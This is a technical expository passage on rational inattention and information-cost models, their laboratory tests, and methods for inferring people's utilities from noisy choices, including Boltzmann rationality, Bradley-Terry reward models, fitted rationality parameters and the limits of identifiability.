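The first test of rational inattention is whether any information cost could explain how people respond to incentives. Caplin and Dean (2014) developed such a test in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. Suppose someone answers correctly 80 percent of the time for a prize of 1, but only 70 percent of the time for a prize of 2. Her expected winnings across the two cases are 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.2. Swapping her levels of attention would raise them to 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.3 without changing the total cost of attention, so her choices can't be optimal under any information cost.

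People's choices in experiments are mostly consistent with rational inattention. In a series of laboratory experiments, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found that participants adjusted their attention in response to incentives, as the general model predicts. An earlier version (Dean and Neligh, 2017) also reports that the results violate models with fixed attention, including random utility.

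The Shannon cost is far more demanding than the general model. If two states are equally likely and a correct answer is worth c more than a wrong one, it implies that

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−c/λ))

The log odds of a correct answer are c/λ, so doubling the stakes doubles the log odds. Measuring accuracy at one stake is therefore enough to calculate λ and predict accuracy at every other stake. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, tested this by showing people displays of red and blue balls. The number of red balls determined which choice paid more, and the experimenters varied how much a correct choice was worth. Participants generally responded less to the stakes than the formula implies. Dean and Neligh also rejected the assumption that costs are linear in Shannon entropy.

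Other information costs allow a slower response. The next table compares three costs, each scaled so that the agent is right 73.1 percent of the time at a stake of 1. The second is a posterior-separable cost in which T is a negative constant times the sum of the logarithms of the posterior probabilities. The third is proportional to the square of mutual information.

| Stake | Shannon cost | Sum of logarithms | Squared mutual information |
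|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.9% | 92.8% |

The accuracy of an agent with a fixed capacity for information would stay at 73.1 percent at every stake. People's accuracy in these experiments falls between that and the values in the Shannon column. Caplin and Dean proposed a class of generalised entropy costs to match this behaviour. A family of costs that contains both the Shannon cost and the sum of logarithms needs a second parameter, in addition to λ, to determine how quickly accuracy rises with the stakes. To estimate this second parameter, a researcher has to observe the same person at several stakes, because all of these costs can produce the same accuracy at any single stake.

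Research on policy compression has led to a similar correction. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, ran four experiments in which people learned to match pictures with keys. The first, with 97 participants, varied the pause between trials. The next two, with 99 and 153, varied the number of pictures. These three experiments used blocks of about three minutes, so taking longer over one answer left less time for others. The fourth, with 119 participants, varied the prize and gave every trial the same length. Longer pauses, more pictures and larger prizes all raised the mutual information between picture and key, but it was generally below the level that would have earned people the most.

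Liu and colleagues then compared three models, in which mutual information carries no penalty, a constant penalty per bit, or a penalty per bit that rises with use. The constant penalty is the standard assumption of rational inattention. The model with the rising penalty, which is a linear term plus a squared one, predicted left-out data best in all four experiments, beating the constant-penalty model by 28, 37, 34 and 127 units of log probability. The squared term means that accuracy improves by less and less as the stakes rise, as in the last column of the table. Liu and colleagues had preregistered the behavioural tests but devised the comparison of penalties afterwards.

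The fourth experiment also challenges the assumption that participants want only what the experimenter pays for. In the low-prize condition, the best and worst performance over the whole block differed in pay by less than a cent, so anyone who found attention even slightly effortful should have ignored the pictures, but people attended to them anyway. To fit the models, Liu and colleagues had to assume that participants valued a correct answer in this condition at 75 percent of its value in the high-prize condition, where the main prize was a hundred times larger. The figure of 127 units depends on this 75 percent value.

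Such motives can make people look unresponsive even if their λ is constant. If being right is worth as much to someone as the smallest prize, quadrupling the prize multiplies her total stake by only 2.5. Averaging over different people has a similar effect. If λ is 0.4 for half of a group and 5 for the other half, the group is right 74 percent of the time at a stake of 1 and 80 percent at a stake of 2, though every member follows the Shannon formula. People may also value extra money less the more they have already won. Satisfaction from being right is harder to remove than the other two effects. Experimenters can avoid the averaging problem by collecting enough choices from each person to fit people separately. They can avoid the declining value of money by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, because expected utility is linear in probabilities.

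### States that look alike

The second clear failure of the Shannon cost concerns perceptual distance, or how different two states look. Suppose a display has 100 balls, of which 47, 49, 51 or 53 are red, each with equal probability. A person earns 1 for saying correctly whether most are red. As in the earlier example of red and blue dots, the Shannon cost does not depend on how close the count is to 50. With λ = 1, it predicts that she will be right 73 percent of the time for all four counts.

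Dean and Neligh found that a cost that makes some states harder to tell apart fits behaviour better. The economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed one, based on neighbourhoods, which are sets of similar states. The agent pays separately for information that distinguishes the states within each neighbourhood:

cost = Σ c(N) p(N) I(S;A|N)

The sum runs over neighbourhoods N. Here c(N) is the cost per unit of information in neighbourhood N, p(N) is the prior probability that the state lies in N, and the last term is the mutual information between state and action given that the state lies in N. If a single neighbourhood contains every state, the sum is the Shannon cost.

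If each pair of adjacent displays in the example is a neighbourhood with a penalty of 2.67 per nat, sharp changes in behaviour between adjacent displays incur a large penalty. The best policy therefore spreads the change over the whole range.

| Red balls | Probability of answering "mostly red" | Accuracy | Accuracy under the Shannon cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.20 | 80% | 73% |
| 49 | 0.33 | 67% | 73% |
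| 51 | 0.67 | 67% | 73% |
| 53 | 0.80 | 80% | 73% |

Average accuracy is 73 percent under both cost functions, so an observer who looked only at the average would notice nothing wrong. An observer who applied the Shannon model to each display would conclude that the prize was worth twice as much at 47 and 53 as at 49 and 51.

The neighbourhood cost also weakens the response to stakes. If the prize doubles, average accuracy rises to 85 percent, compared with 88 percent under the Shannon cost. Part of the apparently weak response to incentives in an experiment with balls may therefore come from displays that are hard to tell apart. Dean and Neligh's best-fitting model still includes both a flexible response to incentives and differences in how hard states are to distinguish.

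Modelling perceptual distance can require many free parameters. A row of 20 states has 19 adjacent pairs, and each could have its own parameter for how hard the two states are to tell apart. Setting these parameters equal leaves only one, the same as for the Shannon cost, but the modeller has to decide in advance which states are neighbours. Counts of balls have an obvious order, but it is much less clear which health plans a customer would confuse when they differ in price, doctors and cover. She might confuse two plans because their names are similar.

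### From the laboratory to consumer choice

These models are harder to test in the field because a researcher needs to know what the options were really worth to a customer and what she believed about them beforehand, and shop records contain neither. Marketing researchers mostly rely on random-utility models, in which customers already know what every product is worth to them.

Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*, consider how to apply rational inattention to choices among products with several attributes. According to their review, existing applications make restrictive assumptions about beliefs so that the choice probabilities keep the convenient logit form. Their model allows general beliefs. They show that it is empirically identified and can explain findings that are hard to reconcile with random utility.

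General beliefs matter because a shopper may miss a bargain she didn't expect and so didn't look for. They also make the model harder to refute. If few people buy a brand, the explanation within the model could be taste, a low opinion of the brand before looking, or the effort of reading labels. Experimenters can separate these causes in the laboratory by telling participants the probabilities and paying them by a known rule. In the field, a researcher would need something comparable, such as a survey of shoppers' expectations or a price change that some of them had no reason to anticipate.

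Laboratory experiments support the direction of the models' predictions better than their exact form. People choose better when they have more time or more at stake, fall back on frequent actions under pressure, and adapt to how often each situation occurs. But the evidence goes against a constant cost per bit, and against the idea that only payoffs determine how hard two states are to tell apart. A researcher who measures someone's λ in one setting therefore can't assume it will be the same in another. For example, fitting the Shannon formula to the same agent, with the sum-of-logarithms cost from the table of stakes, gives a λ of 1 at the smallest stake, 1.8 at a stake of 4 and 3.2 at a stake of 10.

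## Inferring utilities from noisy choices

An observer who wants to learn someone's preferences has to work in the opposite direction from these experimenters, assuming something about the person's limits and estimating the utilities. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, the logit rule with a uniform default. If a person values each option x at U(x), the probability of choosing option c is

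P(c | U) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(x))

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a canteen serves salad, soup and pie, and an observer has two hypotheses about a man who eats there. If he cares about his health, he values the salad at 2, the soup at 1 and the pie at 0. If he wants a filling meal, he values the pie at 1 and the others at 0. The observer considers the hypotheses equally likely and takes β to be 1. The man picks the pie.

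1. Take the exponential of each utility. For health these are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. For a filling meal they are 1, 1 and 2.718, which add up to 4.718.
2. Divide the pie's term by the total. The likelihood is 1/11.107, or 0.090, if he cares about health and 2.718/4.718, or 0.576, if he wants a filling meal.
3. Multiply each likelihood by its prior probability of 0.5, which gives 0.045 and 0.288.
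4. Divide both by their sum, 0.333. The probability that he cares about health is now 0.135, and the probability that he wants a filling meal is 0.865.

The same arithmetic gives the likelihood of every dish.

| Dish | Likelihood if he cares about health | Likelihood if he wants a filling meal |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.665 | 0.212 |
| Soup | 0.245 | 0.212 |
| Pie | 0.090 | 0.576 |

If he picks the salad the next day, the probability that he cares about health rises from 0.135 to 0.329. If he picks the soup, it rises only to 0.153, because the soup is almost equally likely under both hypotheses. An observer who assumed perfect maximisation would have been certain after the pie that he wanted a filling meal. The salad would then have ruled out that hypothesis too, and the observer would have had no hypothesis left.

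### What errors reveal

With two options, an observer can solve the logit rule for the difference in utility:

U(a) − U(b) = (1/β) ln [p/(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of choosing a. At β = 1, someone who chooses a 73 percent of the time values it about 1 more than b, and someone who chooses it 88 percent of the time values it about 2 more. A perfect maximiser would choose a every time in both cases, so the observer would learn the order of the options but not the size of the gap.

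The size of the utility difference between two options matters when circumstances change. Suppose two commuters both prefer the train to the bus, one by 1 unit of utility and the other by 2. If the train slows down and loses 1.5 units for both, only the first commuter should switch. If both chose perfectly before the change, they always took the train, so their past choices can't show which of them should switch.

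Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved this in *Human irrationality* using a choice between two actions. One action has an unknown whole-number reward from 1 to n, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfect maximiser always takes the first action, so its choices give no information about the unknown reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × reward)). This probability is different for each possible reward, so it identifies the reward exactly.

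The proof assumes the observer knows these probabilities, but in practice the observer has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. If the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and β is 1, a single choice provides 0.018 of the 0.693 nats needed to identify the reward. After 100 choices, the observer would still infer the wrong reward about 3 percent of the time.

Utility gaps are hard to estimate when the chooser makes very few errors or very many. If the gap is 5, there is a 51 percent chance that 100 choices contain no errors at all, and the best-fitting gap is then the largest one the observer considers. At β = 0.1, gaps of 1 and 2 lead to choice rates of 52.5 and 55 percent, and it takes thousands of choices to tell them apart.

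Chan and colleagues also tested whether other kinds of irrationality help an observer. They used simulations because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true rewards. They altered Bellman's equation to simulate agents that, for example, look only a few steps ahead or overestimate their chances of good outcomes. They then ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the type and degree of the irrationality. With 30 observed steps, every type except one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality. Optimism helped most. Extreme settings often made inference worse.

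Short-sighted planning can make an agent's preferences easier to infer. In one simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, every weight led to much the same merge, and the observer learned 0.004 of a possible 1.386 nats. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the higher weights led it to overtake by leaving the road, and the observer learned 0.696 nats.

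These gains depend on a correct model of the driver. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, inference was sometimes so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. Inference was often much better when the observer knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact degree. Even if a person does follow the logit rule, the observer needs other information to set β, because choice rates alone don't separate it from the scale of the utilities.

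### Satisficing and maximum entropy

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the logit rule as a model of Simon's satisficing. They describe a satisficing person as someone whose average utility falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many sets of choice probabilities have the same shortfall, and Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy so as to assume nothing else about the person. The problem is to maximise −Σ p(x) ln p(x) while keeping the expected utility at its required level and the probabilities adding up to 1. With multipliers β and μ for these two constraints, the best probabilities satisfy

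−ln p(x) − 1 + βU(x) − μ = 0

for every option, so p(x) is proportional to exp(βU(x)). The shortfall determines β. For three options with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0, or random choice. A shortfall of 0.25 gives β = 1.67, and a shortfall of 0.1 gives β = 3.45.

This is the solution of the free-energy model with a uniform default, except that Jeon and colleagues fix the expected utility and derive β from it. They consider their derivation much simpler than Ortega and Braun's, and conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent.

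That conclusion is too strong, because their condition restricts only the average shortfall. Suppose a man looks at the three options in random order and takes the first one worth at least 0.4, as Simon's house seller would. He takes each of the two better options half the time and never takes the worst. His average shortfall is 0.25. The logit rule with the same average shortfall (β = 1.67) predicts probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. The derivation gives the rule an observer should assume when he knows only a person's average success, but it doesn't show that people who satisfice follow that rule.

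### Choices from different sets

Jeon and colleagues' main aim is to use one formula to let a robot learn from many kinds of human behaviour. They treat each kind as a choice from a set of options, though the person may never see the options listed. A grounding function translates each option into something the robot could do, so that a reward function can assign it a value. The logit rule then gives the likelihood of the person's choice under that reward function.

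| Behaviour | Options the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or continuing as planned |

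*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in the same way, including numerical ratings.

The set of options determines what a choice can reveal. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person chooses between a path over the rug and one around it, and both reach the goal, the choice shows how the person feels about the rug but not whether the robot should reach the goal. A demonstration reveals both, because the person could also have shown a path that stopped short. A correction reveals nothing about the goal, because every corrected trajectory still ends there.

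A mistake about the set of available options can distort the inference. Suppose the man in the canteen picks the soup on the first day. If all three dishes are available, the probability that he cares about his health rises only from 0.5 to 0.54. If the salad has run out, it rises to 0.73, because a man who wanted a filling meal would probably have taken the pie. An observer who doesn't know that the salad has run out will miss most of this evidence. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the same risk when the observer has to guess the set.

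Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice of a complete trajectory. When outcomes are random, this version of the maximum-entropy model leads to wrong inferences about attitudes to gambling. Later work on several kinds of feedback usually applies the logit rule to each action instead.

When a person gives several kinds of feedback, the observer multiplies the likelihoods of the feedback, using a separate β for each kind. This assumes the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. The person's choice of which kind to give can also be evidence. Someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it probably thinks it was about to do something bad.

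People who know that a robot is learning from them may also demonstrate whatever is most instructive instead of what earns the most reward. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) compared an observer who assumes that the person is teaching with one who assumes that the person is pursuing reward. She proved that the second, simpler assumption is more robust whenever the human and the robot share a payoff, and experiments with human data supported this.

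### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers of language models use the two-option case of this likelihood in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same request, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

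P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Under the logit rule with two options and β = 1, the fitted scores of answers A and B differ by 1 if raters prefer A 73 percent of the time, and by 2 if they prefer it 88 percent of the time. In this model, raters disagree because the answers are close in value, but real raters may also disagree because they want different things. If 73 percent of raters strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B, the scores still differ by 1.

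*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that adds the same probability of error to every comparison. This makes mistakes on easy questions less surprising. Under the standard model, a rater picks the worse of two answers whose scores differ by 10 about once in 22,000 comparisons. If raters also answer at random a tenth of the time, it happens about once in 20. Without this change, a few careless answers can make the fitted scores much closer together than they should be.

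### A separate β for each kind of feedback

A person may find it easy to say which of two trajectories is better but hard to steer a robot along the best one. A single β for both will then overestimate the quality of the demonstrations, underestimate that of the comparisons, or both. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fitted β to each kind of feedback separately. They told people the rewards, asked for feedback based on them, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They could then use that β to infer rewards they didn't know.

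They first tested the method in simulations, on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles where the reward depended on the colours an agent stepped on. They fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback on four known reward functions, then inferred a new reward function from five more pieces. When the simulated person made many mistakes, inferences using the fitted β were far better than those using a default of 1, and about as good as those using the true β.

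Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. To see why, suppose the man in the canteen example cares about his health but picks the pie one day. The table gives the probability that the observer, who started at 50 percent, then assigns to the truth.

| Assumed β | Probability that he cares about health |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

An observer who assumes a high β treats a mistaken choice as strong evidence of what the person wants. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β, so assuming a low value does little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β when in doubt.

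This advice is sound for an observer who only needs to decide what to do, but less so for one who wants to know how strongly a person prefers one option to another, because halving the assumed β doubles every estimated difference in utility. In the simulations, underestimating β hardly affected how well an agent performed with the inferred reward, but made the estimated reward values less accurate.

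Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. Participants had unlimited time for the comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth. Compared with using a default of 1, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The improvement was clearest when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). Seven people are too few to establish typical values of β, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback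 partly reflects how hard the researchers made the demonstrations.

An algorithm that chooses its own questions also needs β to predict how much it will learn from an answer. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning, but in that experiment they treated every answer as free of mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative from the start if β is low, even if it is equally low for both kinds of feedback. A person who gives a demonstration almost at random, from thousands of possible trajectories, will usually pick one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can offer two trajectories that differ in exactly the respect the algorithm needs to learn about.

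Fitting β can also partly make up for systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was both short-sighted and overly influenced by the best moment of an experience. They measured how much reward an agent lost by acting on the inferred reward, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. The loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. But fitting β brought no improvement when the bias was optimism.

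Later researchers have been more ready to let β vary than to measure it. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) proposed splitting β into contributions from the type of feedback, the task and the stage of training, and the survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback cites work in which β varies with the rater and the question. *MAVRL* (2026) uses separate values for comparisons and demonstrations, but does so to generate simulated feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same β in the likelihoods of demonstrations, corrections and switching off.

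According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning still require their designers to specify β. In its experiments, the observer tried four assumed values of β for each of four simulated demonstrators, which ranged from random to optimal. With little data, assuming a value below the true one gave the best results, which agrees with the advice from 2022. The paper leaves the joint estimation of β and rewards to future work.

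### A person who is still learning

All these methods assume that people already know what they like. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers, and an observer who treats her early choices as considered preferences will misjudge her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in such cases. The learner finds out how rewarding each choice was after making it, but the observer sees only the choices and has to estimate the rewards at every step.

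Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a no-regret learner. The learner's regret after T choices is the total reward that the best option would have brought minus the total reward received. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice falls to zero as T grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer can estimate them by assuming that the learner's latest choice is worth 1 and everything else 0. The researchers prove that someone who acted on these estimates would have a total regret at most 1 above the upper bound on the learner's regret. The observer therefore does nearly as well as the learner at finding the best option.

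No method can guarantee more than that. Suppose a man eats salad in the canteen every day. He has no regret if salad is worth 1 and the other two dishes are worth nothing, or if all three are worth a third. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of days. This is a worst case, and a learner who experiments more may reveal more.

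The other type of learner follows the logit rule at every step, using its current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates gradually converge to the true values. Such a learner continues to make mistakes even when it knows all the rewards, so its choices continue to reveal the gaps between them. The observer records the fraction of choices that went to each option, p(a), and estimates

R(a) = (1/β) [ln p(a) − average of ln p] + constant

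where the average runs over all the options. For example, suppose the man in the canteen values salad, soup and pie at 2, 1 and 0 and has β = 1, but picks at random for the first 100 days because he has not yet found out what he likes. If his later choices match the logit rule exactly, the observer's estimates after 1,000 days are 1.87, 0.96 and 0.16. After 10,000 days they are 1.99, 1.00 and 0.02, as the early choices matter less and less.

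Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way with high probability if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards, and the learner has tried every option. They extend the result to problems with several states by giving less weight to states that the learner rarely visits. The bound on the error is larger when the learner rarely chooses some option, because the observer has little data about it.

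Two conjectures remain unproven, one for a single repeated choice and one for problems with several states. They concern how quickly an observer can learn to predict the logit learner's behaviour, measured by the KL divergence between the predicted and true choice probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a proof would also limit the loss from acting on the estimates. For a repeated choice, their existing result already implies a weaker bound, which is that the divergence is at most 2βδ if every estimated reward is within δ of the truth. This bound becomes very loose when some option is rarely chosen, whereas the conjectured bound doesn't depend on how often each option is chosen.

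Earlier methods assumed more about how the person learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees data from each successive stage of the learner's policy and looks for the reward that explains the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the recorded states and actions, but assumes that the learning rate is small and known to the observer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that the learner's estimates improve fast enough. They acknowledge that even this is a strong requirement for a person with limited abilities, because the estimates must eventually become exact.

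## What choices alone cannot separate, and which data can

A learner's early mistakes matter less as her record of choices grows. But a longer record can't always show what a person wants or what limits her, because two people with different wants and different limits can choose every option with exactly the same probability. Economists call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Several quantities in the information-theoretic models are not identifiable from choices in a single situation. To learn them, an observer has to change the situation or record something besides the choice.

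### The scale of utility

The logit rule contains utility and β only as the product βU, so if every utility triples and β falls to a third, all the probabilities stay the same. The man in the canteen who values salad, soup and pie at 2, 1 and 0 and has β = 1 therefore chooses each dish with the same probability as a man who values them at 6, 3 and 0 and has β = 1/3. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can infer from his choices that salad leads pie by twice as much as soup does, but we can't separate how much he cares from how carefully he chooses.

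This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting one person's next lunch, but it does for comparing people. Suppose the canteen can keep only one of two dishes. Ann picks the first 73 percent of the time, and Ben picks the second 88 percent of the time. If they have the same β, Ben's preference is twice as strong as Ann's, but if Ben's β is three times Ann's, her preference is stronger.

Varying the prices makes it possible to measure a preference in euros without knowing β. If a man's default is uniform, some discount on the pie will make him choose the pie and the salad equally often, and that discount measures the difference between the dishes. Experimenters also set the scale in money when they pay for correct answers. A euro may still be worth more to Ann than to Ben, so these methods compare what they would pay, not how much each would gain.

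### Default or desire

When the default isn't uniform, the log odds of option a over option b have two parts:

ln [p(a)/p(b)] = ln [p0(a)/p0(b)] + β[U(a) − U(b)]

An observer of a single situation learns only the sum of each option's utility, multiplied by β, and the log of its default probability. In the earlier three-option example, where A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the default leads the agent to choose C most often at β = 1. An observer who assumes a uniform default and sets C's utility at 0 will infer −0.75 for B and −0.95 for A, which reverses the true order. Seeing more choices in the same situation would only make the observer more confident in the wrong order.

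Changing the stakes or the time limit gives the observer more to work with.

| Situation | Log odds of A over C | Log odds of B over C |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −0.95 | −0.75 |
| β = 1, all utilities doubled | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| β = 5 | 3.05 | 1.25 |

Doubling the utilities adds 1 to the first log odds and 0.5 to the second. With β = 1, these increases equal the true utility advantages of A and B over C. Subtracting them from the first row separates the default from βU, leaving −1.95 and −1.25, the logarithms of the default odds of 1 to 7 and 2 to 7.

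Giving people more time to deliberate works less well, because the experimenter rarely knows how much it raises β. Between the first row and the last, the log odds of A and B against C rise by 4 and 2. An observer who knows only that β went up can infer that A's advantage over C is twice B's, which is enough to recover the true order. The default remains unknown however many time limits are tested, because adding the same amount to every β and changing the default to compensate gives the same probabilities at every limit. Ortega and Stocker solved this problem in their puzzle experiment by taking each participant's default from that person's overall answer frequencies. Another way would be to set a limit so short that nobody can deliberate, and read the default directly from the answers.

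Both methods require the default to stay fixed while the situation changes. Under rational inattention, the default changes too, because the weights p(a) depend on the stakes. In the two-state example with a prior of 0.7 on state 1, doubling the payoffs lowers the overall probability of action 1 from 0.93 to 0.76. In state 2, the probability of taking the correct action, action 2, rises from 0.16 to 0.70. An observer who applied the fixed-default calculation to the choices in state 2 would estimate the advantage of action 2 as 2.46 instead of 1.

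Varying the menu may not help. In the free-energy model, removing option B leaves the odds between A and C unchanged as long as their default odds stay the same, so the smaller menu adds no information about those two options. Changing the menu helps when it moves the default from one outcome to another. Suppose a marketplace randomly assigns new customers to the old or the new health plan, and a year later each customer's default puts probability 0.9 on whichever plan she holds. If the new plan is worth 1 more and β = 1, 23 percent of customers with the old plan and 96 percent of those with the new one will choose the new plan. The log odds of choosing the new plan are −1.20 and 3.20 for the two groups. Their average is 1, the advantage of the new plan, and half the difference between them is 2.20, the strength of the habit. Random assignment matters because customers who picked their own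 plans would differ in taste as well as in habit.

### Beliefs and tastes

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces a related problem to the economists Block and Marschak, who in 1960 described a man who sometimes picks one desirable object and sometimes another. He may have trouble perceiving how the objects differ, or he may perceive the differences perfectly and like both about equally. They called these causes perceptibility and desirability, and noted that predictions may depend on which one explains his choices. For example, better labels would change his choices in the first case but not in the second.

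Block and Marschak then developed their theory for ordinary choice data, which can't separate the two causes. Caplin argues that economists have to collect richer data, such as people's stated beliefs, the time they take to decide and the order in which they search. He most strongly emphasizes state-dependent choice data, records of how often a person takes each action in each known state of the world. Ernst Weber introduced such data into the study of perception in 1834, but economists began using them only recently.

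With these data, an observer who accepts the Shannon cost can undo the effect of the weights. The agent in the two-state example takes action 2 only 16 percent of the time in state 2, but even less often overall, at 7 percent. Dividing the odds of action 2 in state 2 by its overall odds gives a ratio of e, and the logarithm of this ratio is the true advantage of action 2 divided by λ.

This works if the agent's beliefs match the frequencies in the data. If they don't, the overall frequencies no longer equal the weights, and beliefs and tastes are confounded again. With λ = 1, the three people in the next table would make identical choices in each state.

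| The person's prior on state 1 | Advantage of action 1 in state 1 | Advantage of action 1 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | −1.56 |

The first person thinks the states are equally likely and has a taste for action 1 worth 0.37. The third is nearly sure of state 1 but dislikes action 1. Only the difference between the two columns, which is always 2, can be identified from choices. Telling participants the probabilities removes the confound only if they believe what they are told.

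A customer choosing insurance may be unsure both of what will happen to her and of what each plan offers. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) argues that the usual model of actions and states handles this badly. If the modeller treats a plan's features as part of the action, the customer knows them without effort. If the modeller treats them as part of the state, her private knowledge of her own risks can have no effect on the choices the model predicts. The paper also notes that the model may not predict a unique set of choice probabilities.

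*Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes* (Reynaert, Xu and Zhao, 2025) offers two econometric methods for estimating preferences without observing what people expect. The first approximates the unknown variation in people's information with a limited number of groups and gives a single estimate of preferences. The second assumes only partial knowledge of people's information and gives a range.

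### Two tests for costly attention

The Shannon cost fits laboratory behaviour poorly, so an observer may prefer to assume only that attention has some cost. Caplin and Dean's general test consists of two conditions on state-dependent choice data. The first, no improving action switches, concerns what a person does with the information she has. Whenever she takes action a, no other action b may have a higher expected utility:

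Σ p(s) p(a|s) [U(a,s) − U(b,s)] ≥ 0

For example, a screen is mostly red or mostly blue with equal probability, and a participant says which. She says "red" on 90 percent of the red screens and on 60 percent of the blue ones. When she says "red", the screen is red 60 percent of the time, and when she says "blue", it is blue 80 percent of the time. If both correct answers pay 1, she can't gain by switching. If a correct "blue" pays 2 and a correct "red" still pays 1, she fails the test, because when she says "red" she earns 0.6 on average and would earn 0.8 by saying "blue".

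The second condition, no improving attention cycles, requires that no exchange of attention strategies between problems with the same prior would raise her total expected utility. In the screen example, one strategy rarely misses a red screen and another rarely misses a blue one.

| Strategy | Says "red" on red screens | Says "red" on blue screens | Expected prize if "red" pays 2 and "blue" 1 | Expected prize if "red" pays 1 and "blue" 2 |
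|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for red | 90% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Watch for blue | 60% | 10% | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Suppose a participant watches for blue when red pays more and watches for red when blue pays more. She is right 75 percent of the time in both problems, and she passes the first test in both because each answer is the better one given what she has seen. But her expected prizes add up to 2.10, and swapping the strategies between the problems would raise the total to 2.40. As in the earlier example of someone who was less accurate for the larger prize, the swap wouldn't change the total cost of attention, so no cost function can make her behaviour optimal. With three or more problems, the condition also rules out gains from rotating strategies among more than two of them.

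Caplin and Dean proved that the data satisfy both conditions exactly when some information cost would make the choices optimal. A person with a fixed capacity for attention has to pass a stricter test. Any strategy she uses in one problem is available in all the others, so the strategy she uses in each problem must be the best of them for that problem. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time for a small prize and 80 percent for a large one can satisfy both conditions but cannot pass the stricter test.

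The second condition resembles the ban on cycles in revealed preference theory. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that it is a special case of GARP, the axiom that Varian tested on the hospital patients. Unlike a shopper's purchases, which appear in the record, an attention strategy has to be worked out from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

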